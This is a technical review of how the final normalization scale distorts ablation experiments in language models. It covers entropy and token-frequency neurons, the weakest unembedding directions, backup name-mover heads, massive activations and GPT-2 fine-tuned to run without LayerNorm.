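The paper reports no frozen-scale comparison, but its design rules out rescaling as the main explanation. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, and rescaling doesn't change which token that is. An edit in the last layer also can't affect later tokens through attention. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm without a bias, the changed answers must therefore come from the neurons' direct effects on the logits, apart from rounding errors in near ties. In the three LayerNorm models, the bias could let rescaling change the top token when the highest logits are very close.

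So the experiment measured the small effect that these neurons still have outside the scale. This effect can dominate when activations are extreme. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons three standard deviations above their averages (or to their maximum, if lower) changed the type of 99.5% of the answers. Selecting neurons by their weights does not guarantee that ablating them acts only through the scale. The boundary of the null space is also partly a matter of judgement. For GPT-2 Small, Tighidet and colleagues included 40 directions, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12.

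### Base and post-trained models

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions, and it often changes how confident the model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether changes in entropy neurons could explain this. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar.

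Du and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions in the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. In five comparisons, eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons were the same in both models. For the shared neurons, a ratio combining weight norm and LogitVar differed by less than 1% on average in four comparisons and by about 2% in Llama-2-7B. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

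The overlap shows that post-training leaves these neurons' output weights almost unchanged, but a neuron's effect on the scale also depends on how strongly it activates. In the repeated-text experiment, the activation of neuron 11.2378 changed greatly between the first and second copies, although the model's weights stayed the same. Post-training could similarly change the signals that reach an entropy neuron without changing the neuron. Du and colleagues did not compare activations or ablate the neurons.

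Du and colleagues may also have missed some relevant neurons, because they kept only neurons with large weights in Llama-3.1-8B. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons most closely tied to the null space had relatively small weights. A more direct test would be to mean-ablate both kinds of neurons in the base and post-trained models, and measure the entropy with the scale recomputed and with it frozen.

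## Token-frequency directions and the weakest directions of the unembedding

Some entropy neurons affect the logits almost entirely through the normalization scale. Most output directions also affect particular logits directly, so removing one can change those logits and, by changing the residual's length, the scale at the same time. This is true of directions that favour common tokens and of the directions to which the unembedding responds most weakly. In experiments on either kind, it matters a lot whether the edit comes before or after the final normalization, because only an edit before it can change the scale.

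### Token frequency as a direction in logit space

A model that is unsure of the next token can fall back on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move a prediction towards or away from this frequency distribution. For Pythia-410M, they counted the tokens in The Pile and computed for every token i

vᵢ = log pᵢ − (average of log p over the vocabulary)

where pᵢ is the token's share of the text. The vector v has one entry per token, so it is a direction in the space of logits, not in the residual stream. Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens over rare ones.

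They then set one last-layer neuron at a time to its average activation and let the model compute new logits z′. To see how much of the neuron's effect ran through v, they restored the component of the logits along v to its original value:

z̃ = z′ + ((z·v − z′·v) / ‖v‖²)·v

The frequency-mediated share is 1 minus the ratio of the loss change with z̃ to the loss change with z′. The correction does not change the scale, because it is applied to the logits, after the model has divided by the scale. However, z′ is computed with a recomputed scale, so the method separates the effect of frequency from all other effects but does not separate the footprint from the effect of the scale.

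A neuron without a footprint can therefore look like a frequency neuron. Suppose "red", "green" and "blue" have logits 4, 2 and 0, and their log frequencies make v equal to (1, 0, −1). Ablating a neuron that acts only through the scale changes the logits to 5, 2.5 and 0. The correction then changes them to 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5, which restores the original probabilities. The frequency-mediated share is 1, although the neuron doesn't directly promote any token. Real logits are not proportional to log frequency, so the error would be smaller, but it disappears only if the experimenter also freezes the scale when ablating the neuron.

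In Pythia-410M, several last-layer neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, had a clearly positive share. For five selected neurons, the effect on the loss fell substantially when the frequency component was restored to its original value. Ablating token frequency neurons changed the distance between the model's output and the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the largest shares were about 0.6. Some neurons had negative shares, meaning their effect through v opposed the rest of their effect.

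The evidence that neuron 23.417 of Pythia-410M is a token-frequency neuron does not come only from ablation. Its output weights also have a negative projection on the frequency direction, which is a property of the footprint and does not depend on the scale. The negative sign is surprising because higher activation of this neuron moves the prediction towards the frequency distribution. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average favours common tokens more than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings its prediction closer to the true frequencies.

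### Removing the bias after the division

In a LayerNorm model, deleting the final LayerNorm's bias changes the preference for common tokens without affecting the scale. LayerNorm adds this bias after dividing, so deleting it leaves W·x/S unchanged. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, deleted the bias in GPT-2 and measured how far the model's average prediction was from the word frequencies of its training text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

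| Model | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the bias, the models gave rare words more probability and common words less. In GPT-2 Small, the logits that the bias produces have a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. The larger models rely on the bias much less.

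When a neuron that acts through the scale raises S, the term W·x/S shrinks but the bias term b does not, so the prediction drifts towards the tokens that b favours, which in GPT-2 Small are the common ones. This may partly explain why Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons changed the distance from the frequency distribution far more than token frequency neurons did in GPT-2 Small, but not in Pythia-1B. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

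### A failed attempt to remove the frequency direction

If a model overpredicts common tokens, removing the frequency direction might correct its mistakes. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, tried this on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They chose tasks where the model gives common answers instead of correct ones. When it counts a row of identical letters, for example, it tends to answer with a multiple of ten. They estimated the frequency direction from a sample of web text and ablated it at the last layer.

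The ablation raised accuracy on counting from 11.5% to 19.8% but lowered accuracy on forming acronyms from 12.8% to 6.7%. Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge raised accuracy to 49.2% on counting and 46.3% on acronyms. Zhang and colleagues list the ablation among their failed techniques.

They say the ablation stops the model from writing into the direction, which suggests they edited the residual stream before the final normalization. But they do not say where they made the edit or whether they froze the scale. They also report a "scaling factor" of −10 without explaining it. If this means they multiplied the residual's coefficient along the direction by −10, the edit could have made the residual much longer. At an alignment of 0.3, the residual would become 3.1 times as long, and a recomputed scale would shrink the remaining logits to about a third of their size. If the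 model sampled its answers, that alone would make them much more random. If it always chose the top token, the failure would have to come from the footprint, because rescaling cannot change the top token in Llama 3.

The footprint is itself a problem for such an edit. The component of the unscaled logits along v is

v·(W·x) = (Wᵀ·v)·x

so removing the residual direction d = Wᵀ·v/‖Wᵀ·v‖ sets that component to zero, whatever the scale. But it also subtracts a multiple of W·d from the logits, and W·d is generally not parallel to v. The edit therefore changes other differences between tokens too. The correction in logit space changes only the component along v.

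The failure is not evidence against token frequency neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect runs through v, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model answers better without v. The bias they wanted to remove may also not lie along v. In ordinary text "the" is far more common than any number, but the model's mistake was to prefer 30 to 29. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model represents its prior in a way too complex for linear edits to remove.

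### Outlier coordinates that favour common tokens

Zeroing a few extreme coordinates of Pythia-12b lowers its accuracy and makes its predictions more varied. Macocco and colleagues ran the same experiment on seven other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and called a coordinate an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. Surprisal in the table is the loss on the correct next token.

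| Model | Final normalization | Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy | Different tokens predicted | Median surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | RMSNorm | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 | 1.5 → 2.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | RMSNorm | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 | 1.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen 14B | RMSNorm | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 | 1.4 → 3.2 |
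| Gemma 2 9B | RMSNorm | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| OPT 13B | LayerNorm | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| StableLM 12B | LayerNorm | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 | 1.5 → 3.3 |

In Pythia-12b, a token ten times as common as another is the top prediction about 22 times as often. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero reduces this to 5.5 times. The first four models behave like Pythia-12b, but Gemma and OPT hardly change, and StableLM loses accuracy while its predictions become less varied. Outlier coordinates therefore often favour common tokens, but not in every model.

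Macocco and colleagues do not state whether they zeroed the coordinates before or after the final normalization, but two details suggest they did it after. They compute each logit by multiplying the last-layer activations by the unembedding weights, without dividing in between. They also trace some of the outliers to large gains and biases in the final normalization, which could not affect activations measured before it. If they did zero the coordinates after normalization, the scale stayed the same and every number in the table reflects the footprint.

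If the edit was instead made before the normalization and the model recomputed the scale, the surprisal figures would mix the effect of the edit itself with the effect of the new scale. In the five RMSNorm models, the new scale would not change the accuracy or the number of different tokens, because both depend only on which token has the highest logit. The conclusion about common tokens therefore holds either way in Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen.

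In Pythia-12b, an edit after the normalization deletes the bias along with the activation, and 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the bias belong to outlier coordinates. Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers act almost like a constant. Even when Pythia-12b correctly predicted "States", the outliers added about 5 logits to "the", and the other coordinates had to outweigh them. A bias would produce such a constant, so part of the outliers' effect in Pythia-12b may be the bias effect that Kobayashi and colleagues found in GPT-2. This cannot explain the outliers' effect in the RMSNorm models, which have no bias.

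Selecting coordinates by their size before the normalization could pick out a very different set. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied coordinates of the residual stream that are large on almost every token. They found that the RMSNorm gain for such coordinates is often tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, and concluded that these coordinates serve mainly to rescale the others. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is 30 times as large as each of the rest, and has a gain of 0.006 while the rest have a gain of 1, it is only 0.18 times as large as the others after the normalization and contributes little to the logits. But deleting it before the normalization would amplify all the others by 10%.

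Qiu and colleagues support this view with training experiments on models of about 2 billion parameters. When they replaced the normalizations with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but training became less stable and the final loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22. Their argument is about normalizations throughout the network, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is at the final one.

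### The weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions

Entropy neurons write along directions to which the unembedding barely responds, but this does not show that all of its weakest directions act through the final normalization scale. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested what the weakest directions do when the scale cannot change. The tests used seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

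The first step is to build a single matrix from the normalized residual u to the logits:

W = C·W_U·diag(γ)·R

W is the unembedding with the gain folded in, as before. C also centres the logits, and R removes the uniform direction in the LayerNorm models. Xu computes the singular directions of W, sorts them by singular value and divides them into twenty equal bands. The bottom band holds the 5% of directions that change the logits least.

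The ablation replaces the part of u in this band with its average over 512 calibration documents:

u′ = u − P·(u − μ)

where P projects onto the band and μ is the average of u. This edit comes after the division, so the scale keeps its value from the unmodified run and only the footprint can act. Xu applied it to the 128th token of 1,024 web documents. For comparison, each document also received changes within eight random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, stretched or shrunk to the same length as the band's change.

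As expected, the bottom band moved the logits less than the random changes did. But in all ten models, it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. It raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats and replaced the top token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

### Why a small movement of the logits can matter

The total movement of the logits counts every token in the vocabulary equally, and nearly all of those tokens are implausible in any given context. The effect on the prediction depends on the few plausible ones. For a small change δz, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

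½·Var(δz)

where the variance weights each token by its probability. Xu gives the example of a model that is evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a divergence of ε²/2. Doing the same to two very improbable tokens moves the logits equally far, but the divergence is almost zero.

The weakest directions matter because plausible tokens differ along them more than tokens in the vocabulary generally do. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the model's top two candidates and measured the fraction of its squared length in the bottom band. This share was several times the 5% expected for a random direction. Pairs of tokens sampled by overall frequency had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs sampled uniformly from the vocabulary, and the top two candidates in a given context had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the frequency-matched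 pairs. So these directions help distinguish common tokens from one another, which is different from favouring common tokens over rare ones.

A swap between documents supports this explanation. Xu paired each document with another for which the model's top prediction matched its second-ranked prediction for the first, then copied the bottom-band component from one to the other. In nine models, the swap closed 15–54% of the typical gap in log-odds between the two candidates, beyond what random swaps of the same length achieved. In Qwen3-8B, the result was 13%, with an interval that included zero.

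The effect varies widely between documents. In every model, the median document showed almost no extra loss compared with the random changes, while the 10% of documents with the most extra loss accounted for at least 63% of the total extra loss. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band. The bottom band's effect on the loss is unusually large only relative to how little the band changes the logits.

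### The same ablation with the scale recomputed

Xu repeated the experiment, adding the change to the residual before the normalization and recomputing the scale. Changes in the bottom band still affected the prediction and the loss more than random changes did in every model. Across ten base models and two instruction-tuned models, on web text and code and at several token positions, recomputing the scale multiplied the band's advantage in prediction change by 1.00 to 1.21 and added at most 0.17 nats to the extra loss.

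Part of this increase may come from matching the lengths of the changes. In eight models, the band's change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of an ordinary random ablation, so Xu stretched the random changes by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.4. If the calibration average is small, the band's change shortens the residual, which amplifies the logits. The stretched random changes barely shorten the residual, because subtracting a component about twice reverses it instead of removing it. Freezing the normalization scale removes this imbalance.

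Xu also subtracted from each logit change the part parallel to the original logits, which is what a uniform rescaling would produce. In all ten models, the remaining change still affected the prediction more than the random changes did. Rescaling therefore can't account for the result, even in the runs where it can occur.

In the two Qwen models, the bottom band contains both kinds of direction, including two or three with singular values near zero. These near-zero directions accounted for 43% of the change's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 38% in Qwen3-1.7B, but they can hardly affect the logits except through the scale. When Xu left them out and kept the scale fixed, the band's effect on the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B.

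### Does the result hold at every size?

The main result holds in all seven Pythia models, whether the scale is frozen or recomputed, but the smallest models differ from the rest in how much of the residual lies in the bottom band. The last column compares the squared length of the band's change with that of an unstretched random ablation.

| Model | Directions in total | Directions in the bottom band | Squared length relative to random |
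|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 511 | 26 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-160M | 767 | 38 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,023 | 51 | 2.8–5.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,047 | 102 | 2.8–5.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,047 | 102 | 2.8–5.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,559 | 128 | 2.8–5.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,095 | 205 | 2.8–5.6 |

In the bigger models, removing the weakest 5% of directions is therefore a much larger edit than an ordinary random ablation, and it probably changes the scale more. This is a practical reason to report the alignment for each model. Matching the lengths shows that the larger edit does not fully explain the effect on the prediction.

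The result is also least robust in Pythia-70M. If the experimenter computes its weakest directions from the raw unembedding matrix, without the gain, the band changes the prediction only 0.71 times as much as random changes do, and the extra loss disappears. The result holds in the other nine models with either matrix. With the gain folded in, the only exception among the 56 combinations of model, text type and position was Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code. The seven Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so agreement from Llama and Qwen is stronger evidence than agreement from another Pythia size would be.

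### Weak directions are not always null directions

The weakest directions of an unembedding can have singular values well above zero, which explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that entropy neurons use the weakest directions to avoid affecting the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen singular values nearly vanish. In Xu's ten models, which do not include GPT-2, the singular values decline smoothly into the bottom band, where their mean square is still 31–41% of the average over all directions. The two studies also remove different things, since Xu replaces everything in the band and an entropy neuron supplies only part of it.

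The usual test for entropy neurons could miss a direct effect of this kind because LogitVar gives every token equal weight. A neuron can score very low and still shift the odds between the two most likely tokens. This may help explain why Stolfo and colleagues found that the normalization scale accounts for less of the entropy neurons' effect in Pythia than in GPT-2 Small. Computing the probability-weighted variance of a neuron's logit changes on contexts where it is active would test that directly.

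## Effects that remain when the scale is held fixed

An ablation experiment may suggest that one part of a model takes over from another, or that a few coordinates are vital to the model. Changes in normalization can distort both kinds of result. In 2026, two research teams checked for this distortion by repeating their ablations with the normalization scales frozen. Both still found a large effect, but its size changed.

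### A task with backup heads

Gong and colleagues used a task in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives an object. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads behind this behaviour in 2023. Three heads, called name-movers, copy the correct name to the output. Eight backup name-movers also copy the name but contribute much less while the main three are active. The table shows the results of Gong and colleagues' experiment zeroing the main three. The first three rows give direct contributions to the margin, and the last row gives the margin.

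| | Unmodified model | Three name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three heads contributed almost as much as the entire margin, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28. This is a strong case of self-repair, and changes in the normalization scale can account for part of it.

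The contributions in the table use the final scale of each run, so the backups' increase includes any final rescaling. But rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number. If it had tripled the backups' contribution, it would also have taken the other heads' total from −0.77 to about −2.3, but that total rose to +0.39. This gain is slightly larger than the backups' gain, so the eight backups are not the only heads that respond.

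To test whether the backups' response matters, the team removed the name-movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the unmodified run. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

Removing all eleven heads together lowered the margin by 1.30, nearly twice 0.67, the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. We would expect this if the heads can compensate for each other's removal. But recomputing the normalization scale also makes ablation effects non-additive, so the excess alone doesn't prove that the heads compensate.

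### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues wanted a method that finds backup heads without knowing in advance which heads they are. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much more a head matters once the name-movers are gone:

1. Ablate the candidate head in the unmodified model and record the change in every logit.
2. Ablate the three name-movers, then ablate the candidate as well, and record the further change in every logit.
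3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The size of a change is its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the unmodified model. A backup should have a small effect in step 1 and a larger one in step 2, which gives it a positive score. An irrelevant head has little effect in either step and scores about zero.

The team ranked all 141 heads other than the name-movers and checked how often a known backup ranked above another head. Ranking by the effect in step 1 gave a score (AUC) of 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The effect in step 2 alone gave 0.758, and the difference between the two gave 0.941. But only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads.

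Rescaling can raise a head's score even if the head has no backup role. Suppose removing the name-movers shrinks the final scale enough to amplify all logits by 5%. An unrelated head with the same output as before now changes the logits by 5% more. The variance of those changes is about 10% larger, so the head's score is positive.

### The backups with every scale frozen

Gong and colleagues repeated the calculation with the denominator of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small held at its value from the unmodified run.

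| | Scales recomputed | Scales frozen |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the known backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Average score of the backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average score of the other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

The backups kept 81% of their growth, so most of that growth does not depend on rescaling. The other heads' average score fell below zero, meaning they mattered less on average once the name-movers were removed. Some of them presumably pass information to the name-movers, so removing the name-movers reduces their effect.

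Freezing the scales lowered the average score by 0.014 for the backups and by 0.029 for the other heads, so rescaling had inflated the other heads' scores about twice as much. Pairing each of the 8 backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs. The ranking put about 63 of these pairs in the wrong order with the scales recomputed and about 18 with them frozen. Rescaling therefore made the backups harder to pick out, but it did not create them.

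Changing the type of ablation gives some indirect support for this. The main experiments used zero ablation, which tends to change the residual's length the most. With the scales recomputed, switching from zero to mean ablation raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.974, and switching to resample ablation raised it to 0.961. Less rescaling may partly explain these gains, although zeroing a head also puts the model in a less natural state.

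Freezing every scale, as this control does, also removes the effects of the inner normalizations on later layers, so the drop from 0.076 to 0.062 can't be assigned to the final normalization alone. Gong and colleagues also applied their method to eight other models but report the frozen control only for GPT-2 Small, where the backups are already known.

### Freezing only the final denominator

Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, did isolate the final normalization, but for a different kind of edit. The prompts gave two people different or matching attributes, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and asked about one of them. Shu pushed the residual slightly along a middle-layer direction that tracks how the two attributes relate, and measured how quickly the model's preference for the correct attribute changed. The inner normalizations worked as usual.

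| Model | Final scale recomputed | Final scale frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.0052 | +0.0061 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.0074 | −0.0077 |

Across 64 groups of prompts, freezing the final scale made the average effect 17% larger in Qwen and 3% larger in Llama, so rescaling had slightly reduced the measured effect. The direction helped Qwen choose the right attribute and hindered Llama, whether or not Shu froze the scale. Rescaling can reverse the apparent effect of an edit, but it did not do so here. However, Shu measured the response to a very small edit, and the final scale could matter more when an experimenter removes a whole head or direction.

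### Deleting massive activations

Massive activations are a few entries of the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They usually occur at particular tokens, especially the first in a text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* studies them in models that replace most of their standard attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute and compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

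The experiment with a frozen denominator used two such models, with nominal sizes of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each has 24 layers, 8 of which use standard attention. At the input to each of these eight layers, the team set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero. They did this once while letting the RMSNorm at that input recompute its denominator, and once with the denominator fixed at its value before the deletion. This is an inner normalization, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the final one.

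The choice of denominator matters a great deal for such a vector. Suppose one coordinate is 300 and all the others together have length 30. Normalization makes the others tiny. Deleting the large coordinate and recomputing the scale makes them about ten times as large. If the scale is frozen, they stay tiny, and the attention layer receives a vector with only about a tenth of its usual length.

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), RMSNorm turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. These vectors give the model a stable basis for attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention from later tokens. Deleting the large coordinates removes the constant part whether the scale is recomputed or frozen, so in both cases the layer receives an input unlike its normal one. Recomputing the scale replaces the constant part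 with amplified small coordinates, while freezing it leaves almost nothing there.

The team tested both models on 512 prompts from four tasks that require finding information in a text. The model has to extract particular fields from documents in FDA and SWDE, and complete a statement with the right answer in SQuAD and NQ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 340M, unmodified | 340M, deleted, scale recomputed | 340M, deleted, scale frozen | 1.3B, unmodified | 1.3B, deleted, scale recomputed | 1.3B, deleted, scale frozen |
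|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 38.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 64.8 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| SWDE | 30.5 | 2.3 | 29.7 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD | 27.3 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 37.5 |
| NQ | 19.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| **Average** | **28.9** | **4.5** | **15.2** | **47.1** | **28.9** | **22.3** |

In the smaller model, freezing the denominator recovered 44% of the average loss. All four tasks improved, but SWDE accounted for almost two thirds of the recovery. In the larger model, freezing increased the average loss by 37%. Three tasks got worse, while NQ recovered most of its loss.

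Local rescaling appears to exaggerate the importance of massive activations in the smaller model and to hide part of their importance in the larger one. Experimenters therefore need to measure the direction of the bias in each model, and the results for SWDE and NQ suggest that they need to measure it for each task as well.

Freezing the scale also changes how the two models compare. With the scale recomputed, the deletion lowered the smaller model's average score by 84% and the larger one's by 39%, which makes the smaller model look far more dependent on these coordinates. With the scale frozen, the scores fell by 47% and 53%, respectively. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger one was also trained on five times as much text.

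Both models lost about half or more of their average score even with the scale frozen, so the immediate rescaling cannot explain the whole effect of the deletion. The deletion also changes the direction of the vector that enters the attention layer, which freezing the scale does not undo.

### Why random coordinates were not enough

The team also deleted four random coordinates at each of the same inputs. The average score hardly changed, at 29.3% in the smaller model and 47.1% in the larger, so deleting four arbitrary coordinates does not harm the models. However, random coordinates are too small to change the denominator much.

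A better control would delete four other coordinates of about the same combined size. The team looked for such a set at all 4,096 deletion sites in each model and found none. The four largest coordinates outside the massive ones typically had only 7% of the combined size of the deleted coordinates in one model and 17% in the other. When a few coordinates dominate the vector this much, it contains no size-matched control, so an experimenter has to intervene on the normalization denominator directly.

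Replacing the massive activations with their average over the prompt's tokens gave 21.9% in both models. This was much less harmful than zeroing in the smaller model but more harmful in the larger one. Mean replacement is therefore no safer than freezing as a general correction. It changes both what remains along the deleted coordinates and how much the vector shrinks.

### Checking that the control works

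Both teams checked that freezing itself introduced no error. Gong and colleagues replayed their saved values in an otherwise unmodified run and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. In the experiment on massive activations, freezing left the normalized values of all undeleted coordinates unchanged.

Experiments also differ in which scale they froze. Gong and colleagues used values from the unmodified run, which removes all the rescaling that builds up through the network. The massive activations study took each denominator from the edited run, immediately before the next deletion. This removes only the rescaling caused at that site and leaves in place any changes in scale from earlier deletions.

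Recording the final normalization's divisor is safer than estimating it from the output. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which examines why language models prefer some numbers when any number would be a correct answer, first inferred the divisors by fitting them to the probabilities of the ten digits. A good fit to those probabilities was therefore not independent evidence that the divisors were right. A later test recorded the final residual and the normalization directly, and showed that the change in the divisor did not explain the large difference under study. The paper describes this test as accounting, not as a separate intervention on RMSNorm.

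The frozen and recomputed runs should also use the same tokens and make the same edit. In the deletion experiment, the team chose four coordinates from the unmodified run and deleted those same four in both versions. If they had chosen again after each deletion, the two versions could have removed different coordinates, and the gap between their scores would then have reflected more than the effect of the denominator. Reporting both scores for every task shows where freezing helps and where it hurts, details that are partly lost in the averages for these two models.

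## Language models fine-tuned to run without normalization

Freezing the scale during an ablation imitates a model that divides by a constant, but the weights were trained with a divisor that varies. Researchers have also fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with a constant divisor. In the resulting LN-free models, removing a direction from the final residual can't rescale the remaining logits. However, the fine-tuning changes the weights, so a result from an LN-free model may not hold for the original.

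### Removing the normalizations one at a time

If a constant S̄ replaces the scale, LayerNorm becomes

γ ⊙ (x − μ) / S̄ + β

The next weight matrix can absorb all of this. GPT-2 breaks if every normalization switches to a constant at once, so Heimersheim switched them in stages. After each change to GPT-2 Small, the loss jumped, and further training on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, brought it back down. The order was:

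1. the normalizations before the feed-forward layers
2. the normalizations before the attention layers, but only for the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends
3. the same normalizations for the values, which determine what a head copies
4. the final normalization

Heimersheim treated the values separately because they were more sensitive to the change. The first token and end-of-text markers also temporarily needed their own constant, because their residuals are much longer than those of other tokens.

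The order of removal seems to matter. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), an earlier post about the method, Heimersheim reports that removing the final normalization last raised the loss only slightly. In a run that removed it first, the loss rose very high and was still 3.138 after 400 iterations, compared with a baseline of about 3.0. That run also skipped the usual warm-up training, so the order may not be the only reason for the higher loss.

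The best LN-free model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 3.095 for the original GPT-2 Small. Heimersheim also fine-tuned a control, a copy of GPT-2 Small that received the same training but kept all its normalizations, and it reached 2.966. The extra training on OpenWebText therefore lowered the loss by 0.129 nats, and removing the normalizations raised it by 0.034. On The Pile, removing them raised the loss by 0.05 nats. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

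### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. The original procedure also worked for GPT-2 Medium, but in the two larger models the gradients exploded during training. The team made two main changes. They updated the average scale continually during training instead of measuring it in advance, and they added a second loss that makes the scales more equal:

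extra loss = λ · average of (S_t − S̄)²

Here S_t is the final normalization's scale at token t, S̄ is the average scale of ordinary tokens, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If all tokens have similar scales, replacing each scale with a constant changes the model less.

In GPT-2 Small, the team removed the first normalization at step 20, another every two or three steps after that, and the final one at step 104, then trained until step 300. The runs used 0.3–1% as much data as GPT-2's original training. The procedure remains unstable, and some runs failed and could not be recovered.

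The table shows how much higher the loss is for the LN-free models than for the control or the original. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Training steps | OpenWebText, against control | Filtered Pile, against control | Filtered Pile, against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | +0.067 | +0.065 | +0.086 |
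| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | +0.025 | +0.063 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | +0.014 | +0.009 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.025 |

Comparison with the fine-tuned control isolates the effect of removing normalization better than comparison with the original model does. For GPT-2 Large on the filtered Pile, fine-tuning alone accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.08 nat increase in loss.

On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130.2, while its control had 2.5. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the high average. All three contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from OpenWebText, such as a line break followed by a tab in code. The loss reached 5 million on some tokens, but the median loss was close to the original model's.

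The final normalization would have prevented losses of this size, because it limits how far apart two logits can be. An LN-free model has no such limit, so an unusually long residual can put a wrong token's logit far above the correct one's. These extreme values can skew averages over many texts, so experimenters should check for them in LN-free models.

### What the small loss gaps show

Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they concluded more narrowly that these models do not need LayerNorm to maintain comparable performance once training is over.

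The evidence supports only the claim that GPT-2 can work without normalization after fine-tuning but not before. Average loss is also a poor test of what the normalization scale does, because it can hide a rescaling.

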